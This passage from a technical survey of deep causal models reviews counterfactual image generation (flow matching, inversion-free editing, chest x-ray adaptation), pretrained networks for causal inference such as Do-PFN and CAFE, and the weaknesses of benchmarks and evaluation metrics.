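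The assumption can sometimes be tested using a covariate V that is related to the outcome only through the noise. Braun and colleagues prove that a mechanism is compatible with the data exactly when the noise it recovers is independent of the treatment among units with the same V. They applied this test to an HIV trial, with the counts of two kinds of immune cell after 20 weeks as the outcomes and the counts before treatment as V. The least-cost mechanism passed with a p-value of 0.90, but triangular mechanisms in both orders also passed, with p-values of 0.92 and 0.85. A version of the least-cost mechanism with one noise component reflected failed decisively. The test could not detect rotations of 10 degrees or less, and the three mechanisms that passed differed by less than 7 degrees in the respect it measures. If no covariate carries information about the noise, the assumption cannot be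 tested from the data. Invertible models with two or more dimensions can then fit the data perfectly and assign a unit any counterfactual outcome.

### Imposing the condition during training

Ordinary flow matching pairs each image with random noise, so the map it learns generally does not minimize the average squared distance between noise and image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw a batch of noise points and a batch of images, find the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, and train on those pairs. All the images in a batch must have the same parent values, apart from small differences in continuous ones such as age.

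Pairing noise with data across different parent values can produce wrong counterfactuals. Let X = PA + U, where the parent PA is 0 or 1 and U is uniform between 0 and 1. In a batch that mixes both parent values, the optimal transport pairing gives the lower half of the noise to units with PA = 0 and the upper half to units with PA = 1. The noise now depends on the parent, and the network learns X = 2U for both groups. For a unit with PA = 0 and X = 0.8, it infers U = 0.4. If it extends the same rule to noise values it never saw with PA = 1, it predicts that X would still have been 0.8 under PA = 1, whereas the correct value is 1.8.

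A generator cannot acquire an optimal transport map between noise and images after training, because its weights already determine which noise leads to which image. Running the generator backwards only recovers this pairing, and changing the prompt or using a finer numerical solver does not make it optimal.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the ellipse task with shuffled angles, on which an earlier flow had an error of 607%. The error was 2.30% with ordinary flow matching, 0.76% with least-cost pairing, and 47% with pairing in mixed batches. Most of the improvement over the earlier flow therefore didn't depend on the theorem's condition. The test also suits the method, because each true mechanism only multiplies the two noise components by positive factors and so is a least-cost map.

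De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then trained on chest x-rays from 62,336 people, with sex, race, age and disease as parents. After an intervention on race, a classifier separated the intended groups with an AUC of 0.953 under least-cost pairing, the same as on real images. The AUC was 0.931 under random pairing and 0.87 for the fine-tuned hierarchical autoencoder of 2023. For disease, least-cost pairing did slightly worse than random pairing, with 0.921 compared with 0.930. They suspect hidden confounding or a poor approximation, since they could fit only 64 images in a batch. Matching 64 noise points to 64 images approximates the least-cost map only very roughly in 36,864 dimensions, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to these x-rays. They also warn that good scores are not evidence of identifiability.

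### Abduction and inversion

Many image editors start from a large pretrained generator and recover a noise map by running it backwards. Researchers often call this step abduction. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla and colleagues reserve that word for a procedure that starts from a declared causal model and returns the distribution of its noise given the observation. Inversion starts from a generator G and an image x, and looks for a code z such that

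G(z, c) ≈ x

where c is a condition such as a text prompt. Abduction inherits whatever guarantees the causal model's assumptions provide, but inversion is a numerical procedure with no guarantees of its own. The two coincide if G is the image mechanism of the declared model. A frozen text-to-image generator is not, because nobody trained it as part of a causal model.

The paper therefore splits the task into two steps. For a brain scan, a causal model of the attributes first uses ordinary scalar methods to compute how a change in brain volume would affect ventricle volume. An image map then turns the original scan into one with the new attributes. The map is "faithful" if the resulting scan has exactly the attributes requested.

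Scores based only on attributes cannot distinguish two faithful maps. Both return images with the requested attributes, which depend on the causal model and the original image, not on the map. One map could show the same person at an older age and the other an unrelated older person, and both would score perfectly. Real maps are only approximately faithful, so their scores differ, but only by how much of the requested change appeared. In one of the paper's tests on faces, generating a new face with the requested attributes scored 0.70 for baldness, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for two methods that edited the original.

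### Editing without inversion

Since inversion of a frozen generator has no guarantee to lose, Vishnubhatla and colleagues tried leaving it out. They use an existing editing method, FlowEdit, which moves the original image directly. It starts with z = x and repeats the following steps, with t now running from near 1 (noise) down to 0 (image):

1. Draw fresh noise ε and form a noisy version of the original, s = (1 − t) · x + t · ε.
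2. Shift it by the change made so far, which gives s + (z − x).
3. Predict the velocity at the shifted point with the new attributes and at s with the old ones.
4. Move z by the difference between the two velocities, averaged over several draws of ε.

Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the motion they share and leaves the change due to the attributes. If the new attributes equal the old ones, the difference is zero at every step, so the method returns the original image exactly. Inversion followed by regeneration does not guarantee this, because numerical errors accumulate in both directions.

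With perfect velocities and t starting at 1, this method gives the correct counterfactual when the attribute only shifts a normally distributed outcome. For example, in the model Y = 2X + U, where U is standard normal, it moves a unit with X = 1 and Y = 3 to Y = 1 under X = 0, as abduction does. But if the attribute doubles the standard deviation around a mean of zero, the method moves a unit from 1 to about 1.5, whereas the quantile formula gives 2.

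*CounterFlow* (2026) also avoids noise by training a flow directly from one class of images to another, but it produces visual explanations rather than counterfactuals from an SCM.

### Faces and brain scans

In the first comparison, both methods edit celebrity photographs using Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model that is kept frozen. The F1 scores come from a classifier that detects the requested attribute, and LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between the original and edited photographs (lower is closer).

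| Attribute changed | F1, inversion | F1, inversion-free | LPIPS, inversion | LPIPS, inversion-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Sex | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Baldness | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

The inversion-free method is about as effective as inversion for editing youth and sex, and it stays much closer to the original image. Inversion is clearly more effective for beards and baldness. The inversion-free method's small distance from the original for baldness means little, because it hardly made the edit. Vishnubhatla and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model's training data included few bald people, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because inversion used the same model and did much better.

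They also trained a smaller model on the photographs themselves. With equal computation, the inversion-free method was now more effective for all four attributes (0.36 compared with 0.30 for beards, for example). Its images were also closer to the originals for every attribute except baldness. However, this model often produced similar faces regardless of the original photograph, which neither score detects.

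The second comparison uses brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The intervention enlarges the ventricles to a volume that only 5% of people exceed. Because the scans are aligned, the model can learn a separate pattern over the image for each attribute, which determines where the image changes and by how much. The test covers 273 images from 91 people.

| Measure | Inversion | Inversion-free |
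|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS before any intervention | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| LPIPS after making and undoing the change | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images | 15 | 0 |

Inversion achieves much more of the requested change but damages the scan more. The paper attributes the large gap between the methods after undoing the change to the exact-return property, but that property covers a single edit that requests no change, and undoing requires a second edit between different attributes. The inversion-free method also made smaller changes, so it had less to undo. Doctors studying how enlarged ventricles look would probably prefer inversion, provided they discard the unstable images. The inversion-free method is safer if the surrounding anatomy must stay intact.

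### Chest x-rays from pretrained models

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train a causal generator from scratch. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapt generators already trained on x-rays. Their model, RadCF, compresses each x-ray with an autoencoder and runs flow matching on the compressed codes. The image's causal parents are the patient's age and sex, the direction the x-ray was taken from, and whether there is fluid around the lungs (an effusion).

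They pretrained on 223,414 x-rays from one American hospital without using these parents. To "specialise" the model for another dataset, they add inputs for the parents and train small corrections to the flow's weights. The corrections have 24 million parameters, compared with 766 million when training from scratch. If the new hospital's scanners produce different-looking images, they also retrain the autoencoder. Retraining it reduced the LPIPS error for an unedited x-ray from 0.092 to 0.015. For generators controlled by text, they replace the text input with the parent values.

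Specialisation greatly reduces the data needed. With 5% of the new dataset, the adapted model changed the viewing direction successfully in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. The next table compares RadCF's design with three others, including the flow of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, which works directly on pixels. Its first three columns give the percentage of successful interventions.

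| Method | View | Effusion | Sex | Age error (years) | LPIPS with no change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 97.6 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 22.5 | 0.045 |
| Diffusion | 95.7 | 33.8 | 74.3 | 15.5 | 0.032 |
| Pixel-space flow | 98.4 | 49.7 | 81.8 | 15.2 | 0.011 |
| RadCF | 99.6 | 65.9 | 96.4 | 9.4 | 0.017 |

The autoencoder's high score for effusion reflects fine-tuning against classifiers, and its effusion edits also changed the apparent sex in 23% of images. RadCF best balances making the edit with preserving the original, though the pixel-space flow preserves the original better. The success rates also depend on which classifier is used to measure them. When Xing and colleagues tested the same RadCF images with six other classifiers, the success rate for effusion ranged from 32% to 47%, although the ranking of the methods stayed almost the same.

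These images can be useful even if they are not exact counterfactuals. Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on data in which the viewing direction was increasingly correlated with disease. As this bias grew, the share of diagnoses that changed when RadCF changed only the view rose from 11% to 47%. Accuracy on real images did not reveal this dependence as clearly. In a test of remedies under the strongest bias, adding view-changed x-rays to the training data kept the share at 11.5%, compared with 59.3% without any remedy.

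The pretrained model does not meet the conditions of the transport theorem. RadCF pairs codes with random noise in both pretraining and specialisation, so nothing ensures that its map is the optimal one. The flow is invertible only between noise and codes, so a faint lesion that the encoder discards cannot reappear in any counterfactual. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they give up image-level identifiability and that their assumption of no hidden confounders probably fails in clinical data. For example, frail patients are more often x-rayed lying down, so if frailty is not recorded, an intervention on the viewing direction may also change how ill the patient looks.

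## Networks pretrained on simulated causal models

Most methods so far fit a new causal model to each dataset. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a very large number of small simulated SCMs. The user gives the trained network a table of observational data and a causal question, and the network returns an answer in one pass without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the dataset is part of the network's input.

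*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that the training data have to be simulated because real data do not contain the correct answers needed for training, such as a patient's outcome under a treatment the patient never received. In a simulated SCM, one can intervene and compute these answers.

### Why the output approximates a posterior

These networks are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The prior is the distribution from which the simulator draws its SCMs. Each training step draws an SCM, generates a dataset D from it, and then sets the treatment to t by intervention to produce an outcome y for a unit with covariates x. The loss is −log q(y | do(t), x, D), where q is the probability the network assigns to y.

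Suppose the simulator draws the common-cause coin model with probability w and the copying model otherwise. Both produce the same data, so the network cannot tell which one generated a dataset. When the simulator sets X to 1, Y is 1 in a share 1 − w/2 of all simulations, and the average loss is smallest when the network outputs exactly this share. The Bayesian analyst in the earlier coin example gives the same answer, but the network reaches it without ever computing a posterior over models. In general, the best prediction is an average over all the SCMs ψ that the simulator can draw, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

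p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) p(ψ | x, D) dψ

### Do-PFN

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, apply this idea to interventional queries with a yes/no treatment. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph without cycles, with up to ten variables.
2. Give each variable a mechanism that takes a randomly weighted sum of its parents, applies one of three simple functions (such as squaring) and adds noise.
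3. Generate a table of observational data, with between 10 and 2,200 rows.
4. For each of several new units, generate the covariates as they would be before treatment, then set the treatment and compute the outcome with the same noise.
5. Give the network the table and each new unit's covariates and assigned treatment, and adjust its weights to make the simulated outcomes more probable.

The network never receives the graph. It has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

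Robertson and colleagues prove that this training minimises the KL divergence between the true interventional distribution and the network's prediction, averaged over the simulated SCMs. They stress that this does not make every causal effect estimable. If several SCMs with different effects could have produced the same dataset, the divergence cannot reach zero, and the best possible prediction is a weighted average of their interventional distributions.

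In tests on six small causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each, Do-PFN predicted interventional outcomes significantly better than a random forest, and better than a similar network trained on the same simulator without interventions. Its accuracy was close to that of methods that received the true graph. It did even better at estimating treatment effects, because it tended to overestimate the outcomes with and without treatment by about the same amount, and these errors cancel when one outcome is subtracted from the other.

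One of the six structures had a hidden confounder that made the effect non-identifiable. Do-PFN's predictions were very uncertain there, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. These results are good evidence that the training works, but they are limited evidence about performance on real data, because the test systems used the same three functions and the same range of weights as the training systems. Two further tests used real records of phone sales and law school students, but the "true" effects came from models fitted to an agreed causal graph.

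### CAFE: from interventions to counterfactuals

Do-PFN's input does not include the unit's own observed outcome, so it cannot perform abduction. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that outcome to the input. Its simulator computes each unit's variables twice with the same noise, once as observed and once under an intervention. CAFE takes an observational table, a new treatment value and everything recorded about one unit, and predicts a probability distribution over that unit's counterfactual outcome.

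The simulated systems have 3 to 64 variables and use small random neural networks as mechanisms. Their noise is always additive, and they have no hidden confounders. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the observational distribution and the graph together determine every counterfactual. With unlimited data, the only remaining uncertainty is which graph is correct.

Han and colleagues first tested CAFE on seven synthetic systems whose graphs are identifiable in principle. The table shows the typical error of its counterfactuals when it had 2,000 rows of observational data. The first column of numbers gives the error from assuming that the outcome would not have changed.

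| System | Outcome unchanged | CAREFL | Causal NF | Best of seven fitted methods | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fork, linear | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Fork, nonlinear | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large back-door graph | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Simpson's paradox, nonlinear | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
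| Simpson's paradox, product | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Weak arrows | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

CAFE had the lowest error of the eight methods on six of the seven systems, but no method received the true graph. CAREFL and Causal NF normally need a causal order or graph, so they relied on one estimated from the data, and mistakes in that estimate added to their errors. The test therefore does not show that CAFE is more accurate than a flow given the correct graph. On the two Simpson systems, CAFE's errors were large even though each counterfactual has a single correct answer.

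### Six graphs for one dataset

The next test used a system whose graph is not identifiable. A treatment T, a covariate X and an outcome Y are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 1/2. A linear model with any of the six possible causal orders of these variables fits the data perfectly.

Suppose a unit has T = 1 and Y = 1, and we ask what Y would have been if T had been −1. In the three orders where Y comes before T, Y would still have been 1. In the orders T, X, Y and T, Y, X, it would have been 0, and in the order X, T, Y it would have been 1/3. CAFE's simulator treats all orders alike, so the exact posterior gives these three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The posterior mean is 5/9, which is not the answer under any of the six models.

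The error in CAFE's predicted mean, measured against the exact posterior, fell from 0.46 to 0.09 as the dataset grew from 50 to 1,000 rows. Two methods that learn a distribution over graphs from each dataset had errors of 0.14 and 0.24 at 1,000 rows. The less accurate one, DECI, assigned 93% of its probability to two graphs that cannot reproduce the data. Han and colleagues prove that the exact posterior converges to the three-answer mixture as the data grow, so its spread does not shrink to zero.

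### Adding partial knowledge of the graph

An analyst who knows that the treatment came before the outcome can rule out three of the six orders. The answer would then be 0 with probability 2/3, or 1/3 with probability 1/3. CAFE and Do-PFN have no input for such knowledge. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) adds such an input to a network for interventional queries. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is known to cause the second directly or indirectly, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if the relation is unknown.

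In a transformer, attention scores determine how much each variable's representation draws on the others. The new network adds a learned amount to the score for a known cause and subtracts a learned amount for a known non-cause. A second component summarises each variable's place in the whole causal graph. Training hides varying numbers of the known causal relations, so one network can handle full, partial or no knowledge of the graph.

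In a two-variable example, T causes Y through Y = 0.25T + noise, but the data fit the reverse direction equally well. Without further information, the network gives equal weight to a model in which setting T changes Y and one in which it does not. Once the user specifies that T causes Y, the network predicts the correct effect.

Reuter and colleagues also tested the network on four partly simulated datasets in which the recorded covariates account for all confounding. The table shows the relative error in the estimated average treatment effect. The predictive network was trained on the same simulator without interventions.

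| Dataset | Predictive network | Causal network, no graph information | Causal network, partial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Partial knowledge helped on three datasets. Without it, the causal network was less accurate than the predictive one on ACIC and CPS. Reuter and colleagues attribute the poor results on PSID to a severe imbalance between treated and untreated people. CausalPFN, a network trained only on systems without hidden confounding, did best overall on this benchmark.

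Predictions quickly got worse when a wrong causal direction was entered, while marking the same relation as unknown did much less harm. The method does not cover hidden variables, so a user cannot specify that a confounder may be missing from the data.

### The prior as the identifying assumption

Methods that fit one model per dataset state their identifying assumptions as a graph or a restriction on the mechanisms. Pretrained networks also rely on such assumptions, but theirs are built into the simulator that generates their training data. *CDFM*, a 2026 paper on networks that infer causal graphs, acknowledges that a foundation model's role is to cover a broad range of assumptions rather than remove them.

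In the earlier drug example, the recovery rate if everybody took the drug was 0.3 + 0.4q, where q is the unknown rate for the patients who did not take it. A network trained only on systems without hidden confounders will converge to q = 0.5 and a recovery rate of 0.5. If the simulator includes confounders and makes every value of q equally likely, the network should converge to an even spread of recovery rates from 0.3 to 0.7. If the simulator draws only values of q above 0.8, the spread will run from 0.62 to 0.7. The patient data are the same in all three cases, and more data would not make the answers agree.

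Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, prove that for discrete variables, as the dataset grows, a sufficiently well-trained network's prediction converges to the prior restricted to the SCMs that match the data. *FADO* (2026) states a similar limit for causal explanations. The ends of the prediction's spread are valid bounds only if the prior covers every value compatible with the data, and Bellot and Dhir design their prior to ensure this.

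Do-PFN's prior includes non-identifiable effects so that its predictions can express the resulting uncertainty, while CausalPFN's prior excludes hidden confounding. According to Stith and colleagues, CausalPFN's estimate converges to the true average outcome for given covariates and treatment if and only if that average is identifiable among the SCMs the simulator can draw. A narrow prediction from CausalPFN is therefore not evidence that a real dataset has no hidden confounding.

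### Computational identifiability

Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a definition of identifiability that includes the prior explicitly. Let Θ be the true answer to a causal query and φ(O, x) an estimate from a finite dataset O for a unit or group x. The query is computationally identifiable if some estimator φ in a chosen class satisfies

P(|Θ − φ(O, x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

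The probability is over SCMs drawn from the prior and datasets drawn from those SCMs. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted failure rate δ. To test a query, the analyst trains a network on simulated examples and measures how often its error on new examples is within ε. NeuralID, by contrast, searches for two causal models that fit the data but give different answers to the query.

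A query can be identifiable under one of the two notions but not the other. Suppose the simulator draws the copying coin model 99% of the time and the common-cause model 1% of the time. An estimator that always returns 1 for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is exactly right in 99% of simulations. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the query is computationally identifiable, even though no amount of observational data can distinguish the two models.

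For a new dataset whose true answer is unknown, Bynum and colleagues compute the share of the network's predicted distribution that lies within ε of its median, and call this the probability of identifiability. Any error in the prior or the network also affects this probability.

One of their experiments has a randomised treatment whose effect depends on a recorded variable X and a hidden variable U. With 100 observations, the network could estimate the average effect for each value of X. It could estimate individual effects only when the data also contained each unit's outcome under the opposite treatment, which no real study can record. This makes sense because U does not affect an untreated unit's outcome, so that outcome contains no information about how U would have changed the effect.

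Even with those paired outcomes, the result depended on the network. A network that used attention to match the pairs explained 89% of the variation in individual effects, while one that averaged over the data explained 47%. In some cases, a larger dataset made the estimates of individual effects substantially worse. Theoretical identifiability does not depend on the sample size or the estimator, so a negative result may mean only that this network failed to learn the task.

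### Systems outside the simulator's range

The guarantees for pretrained networks hold on average over simulated systems, and a real system may be unlike any of them. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN's performance depends critically on how well its prior captures real causal complexity. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has yet published research on the quality of priors for causal networks.

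To measure how a gap in the prior can affect accuracy, Han and colleagues trained a second version of CAFE only on back-door systems, in which the treatment always affects the outcome. On such systems, it was about as accurate as the full version. They also tested both versions on a linear fork where the outcome causes the treatment, so changing the treatment should not change the outcome. There, the second version's error was 1.20, compared with 0.00 for the full version.

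CAFE did well on some systems that violate its assumptions. One was a simulated production line with 104 unobserved variables and non-additive noise. The task was to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. At the lower of two forces, CAFE was right 98% of the time, while assuming the result would not change was right 93–94% of the time. On the larger version, with 53 observed variables, CAFE took 0.12 seconds, while DiBS, one of the methods that learn a distribution over graphs, took more than 13 hours. At the higher force, both CAFE and DiBS scored 100%, perhaps because almost every part had the same result. Because the production line is simulated, this test shares the general problems of simulated benchmarks.

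Comparing a real dataset with simulated ones can reveal some mismatches, but not all. For example, CAFE's simulator never draws the sign-flip model, so even a perfectly trained CAFE would give no weight to that model's counterfactuals. The user couldn't detect this mismatch from the dataset, because an additive-noise model generates the same data.

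## How the methods compare in tests and when their assumptions fail

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they did not receive. Researchers therefore test counterfactuals on simulated causal models, whose mechanisms they wrote, or check properties that every correct counterfactual must have. In their position paper *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) state that no real dataset exists for evaluating counterfactual answers.

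Experiments can check interventional answers, but few such checks exist for deep causal models. The closest cases are the brain-stimulation data and the job-training programme. A linear model did almost as well as CAREFL and DCM on the brain-stimulation data, and DCM estimated the programme's average effect to within 60 dollars. Neither case tested a counterfactual about an individual. In their 2024 survey, Poinsot and colleagues describe a study that used the flow-based models of Pawlowski and colleagues to decide which genetic correlations reflect causes of Alzheimer's disease and glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Poinsot and colleagues mention no laboratory test of the selected genes.

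### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

For images, most researchers use scores from Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They treat a model as a black box f(x, pa, pa′), which takes an image x, its parents pa and the new parents pa′, and returns a counterfactual image. With d as a measure of distance, the scores are

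composition = d(x, f(x, pa, pa))

reversibility = d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa))

effectiveness = d(P̂a(f(x, pa, pa′)), pa′)

Composition measures how much the image changes when none of its parent variables are changed. Reversibility measures how much the image differs from the original after an edit is made and then undone. Zero is a perfect score on both. Effectiveness compares the requested parent values with those that a predictor P̂a estimates from the counterfactual image.

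Monteiro and colleagues tested these scores on coloured handwritten digits. Their tests included a function that always returns the original image and an autoencoder that ignores the original and draws a random code.

| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Intended digit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder with a random code | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
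| Ordinary autoencoder | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

Two useless models each do very well on part of the test. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore concludes that the scores show which model is best only if one clearly wins on all three. Repeating the composition test can also reveal a gradual loss of identity. After ten rounds without intervention, the ordinary autoencoder's score worsened from 6.0 to 17.4, almost as bad as the score with a random code.

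Theorems by Galles, Pearl and Halpern show that the three properties hold in every causal model and together characterise counterfactuals. But a function that satisfies them may still belong to the wrong causal model. Suppose handwritten zeros and ones lean left as often as they lean right, by the same amounts. One model keeps a writer's slant when the digit changes, and another mirrors it. Both fit the data and satisfy the three properties, since they return the original image when nothing changes, produce the requested digit and undo their own edits exactly. Yet they predict opposite slants for how the same writer would have written the other digit.

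De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter composition test, which compares different sequences of interventions that should give the same result. The mirroring model would also pass this test, because it is a consistent causal model.

Reversibility makes sense as a metric only if the true mechanism is invertible, which is hard to establish for real images. Effectiveness scores depend on the predictor. When Monteiro and colleagues trained predictors on data where colour depended strongly on the digit, the predictors' digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7% because they could use colour as a shortcut, but the ranking of the generative models hardly changed.

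The same correlation harmed the generative models themselves more. For the ordinary autoencoder, the error in colour after a change of digit rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the colour range, so changing the digit also changed the colour. Giving 1% of the training images a random colour, and resampling the data so that digit and colour were independent, reduced the error to 2.3%. Resampling helped much less without the randomly coloured images, because the data then lacked some combinations of digit and colour.

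Preserving the original and making the edit can also conflict. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 layers of codes to add or remove smiles. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for smiling was 0.85. When they inferred only eight, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

### The image benchmark

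Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared autoencoders, hierarchical autoencoders and GANs on digits, celebrity photographs and brain scans. For each dataset, all the models used the same causal graph and modelled the image's parents with flows. Melistas and colleagues did not measure reversibility because some of the interventions cannot be undone exactly. They added FID to measure realism and the latent divergence score of Sanchez and Tsaftaris to measure unnecessary changes.

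In the table, each score for a digit, an attribute or a volume comes from interventions on that variable. The face results use the larger of two causal graphs.

| Test | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: pixel change without intervention | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
| Digits: the same after ten rounds | 7.70 | 1.55 | 11.70 |
| Digits: intended digit recognised (%) | 77.5 | 97.2 | 45.1 |
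| Faces: perceptual change without intervention | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Faces: age (F1) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Faces: sex (F1) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Faces: beard (F1) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Faces: FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans: FID | 278 | 75 | 114 |

The hierarchical autoencoder scores best in most rows. The GAN's faces look more realistic, but it often changes the person and the background. Even the best model handles beards poorly, and it failed completely when Melistas and colleagues enlarged the face images from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256 pixels.

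The hierarchical autoencoder's advantage on the face attributes is partly circular, because it ignored the requested attributes until Melistas and colleagues fine-tuned it against attribute classifiers, as its inventors had done. The GANs also needed more modification than the table shows. The original design did not converge on digits, and none of the simple adjustments made it converge on brain scans, so the benchmark used other architectures there.

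The benchmark's main results don't cover diffusion models, which then had no version for images with several causally related parents. Rasal and colleagues introduced one in 2025 and evaluated it with the same three scores, and the 2026 RadCF study added tests of flow matching on x-rays. In both studies, the developers of a new method ran the comparison. The results also weaken the case for a single best method, since the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed images best in one study and had the largest reconstruction error in the other.

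### Few methods had met in the same test

The 2024 survey lists 17 deep causal models, counting two versions of the neural causal model as one. It records an experimental comparison with another deep causal model for only five of them, and one of those comparisons was between the two versions of the neural causal model. The survey omits VACA's comparison with CAREFL, which would bring the count to six. The papers also used different simulated systems, so their error rates are hard to compare.

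Small changes to a test can change which method performs best. VACA's inventors used a three-variable system in which the first variable's distribution has two peaks. According to *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs* (2025), Javaloy and colleagues replaced that variable with a normally distributed one when they tested Causal NF. On the original system, Causal NF's default version, whose layers can only shift and stretch the noise, could not reproduce the two peaks. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) cites Javaloy and colleagues' conclusion that VACA is inaccurate and slow as a reason not to use it.

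Tests built from real data have similar problems. RealCause, a popular tool, trains a generator on a real dataset and uses the generator to create test problems with a known effect. On a standard dataset with a true average effect of 4.02, its published error was 0.17. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues repeated the training with 20 random seeds and found an average error of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.77. Across 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the maximum was 9.45. RealCause's ranking of methods also changed.

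They then kept only the generators whose output looked realistic in statistical tests. This filtering changed the error significantly in one of the 100 versions, fewer than the five expected by chance at their significance threshold. A generator can match the observed data well and still have the wrong causal effect built in.

### Tests on random causal models

*CausalProfiler* randomly generates causal graphs, mechanisms, data and questions within limits the user sets. Its developers, several of whom also co-wrote the survey and the position paper, used it to compare four methods from other groups. The table shows the mean squared error of estimated average treatment effects across 500 random systems per row. Every method received the correct graph, and there were no hidden confounders.

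| Systems | DCM | Neural causal model | VACA | Causal NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 15–20 variables, 1,000 samples | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 | 0.463 |
| Neural, 15–20 variables, 1,000 samples | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Neural, 20–25 variables, 1,000 samples | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Neural, 20–25 variables, 50 samples | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows. DCM is best on linear systems and worst when small neural networks generate the data. VACA, which did badly in the tests by Javaloy and colleagues, has the lowest error on the neural systems with 1,000 samples. However, it crashed on 53% of the linear queries and on 5% and 12% of the queries in the next two rows, and its average includes only the queries it answered.

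Averages also don't show whether a method occasionally makes a very large error. DCM's largest error on a linear system was 34, and that one system accounts for almost half of its average error in the first row.

Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 50 nearly tripled DCM's error and more than doubled Causal NF's, but barely changed the errors of the neural causal model and VACA. Those two methods may be robust to small samples, or the effects in the test systems may be so small that a model can score well while learning little. The comparison does not include a baseline that always predicts zero, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

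For counterfactual queries, the developers did guard against this problem by removing every query whose true effect was zero. They tested DCM and Causal NF on systems with discrete variables and 500 samples. An error of 1 in these tests means, for example, predicting no effect when the intervention was certain to change the outcome.

| Systems | DCM | Causal NF |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, 10–15 variables | 0.20 | 0.52 |
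| Four categories, 10–15 variables | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Two categories, 20–30 variables | 0.19 | 0.43 |

These errors are large, and better training could remove only part of them. Both methods were designed for continuous data, and the simulated mechanisms are usually not invertible. As with the coin models, many counterfactuals then cannot be determined from the data, even when the graph is known.

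### Mechanisms that break the rules

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues also tested what happens when Causal NF's assumption of invertible mechanisms fails. In one experiment, they took a three-variable system from the original paper and passed the noise through a function that gives the same output for many inputs, such as a sine wave. The typical counterfactual error was 0.127 before the change and between 0.060 and 0.132 across 17 variants after it.

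The violation did no harm because the system only adds the transformed noise to a function of the parents. If two noise values give the same sum for the observed parent values, they also give the same sum for any other parent values, so it doesn't matter which one the model recovers. The changes also reduced the spread of the noise, which probably explains why most errors fell.

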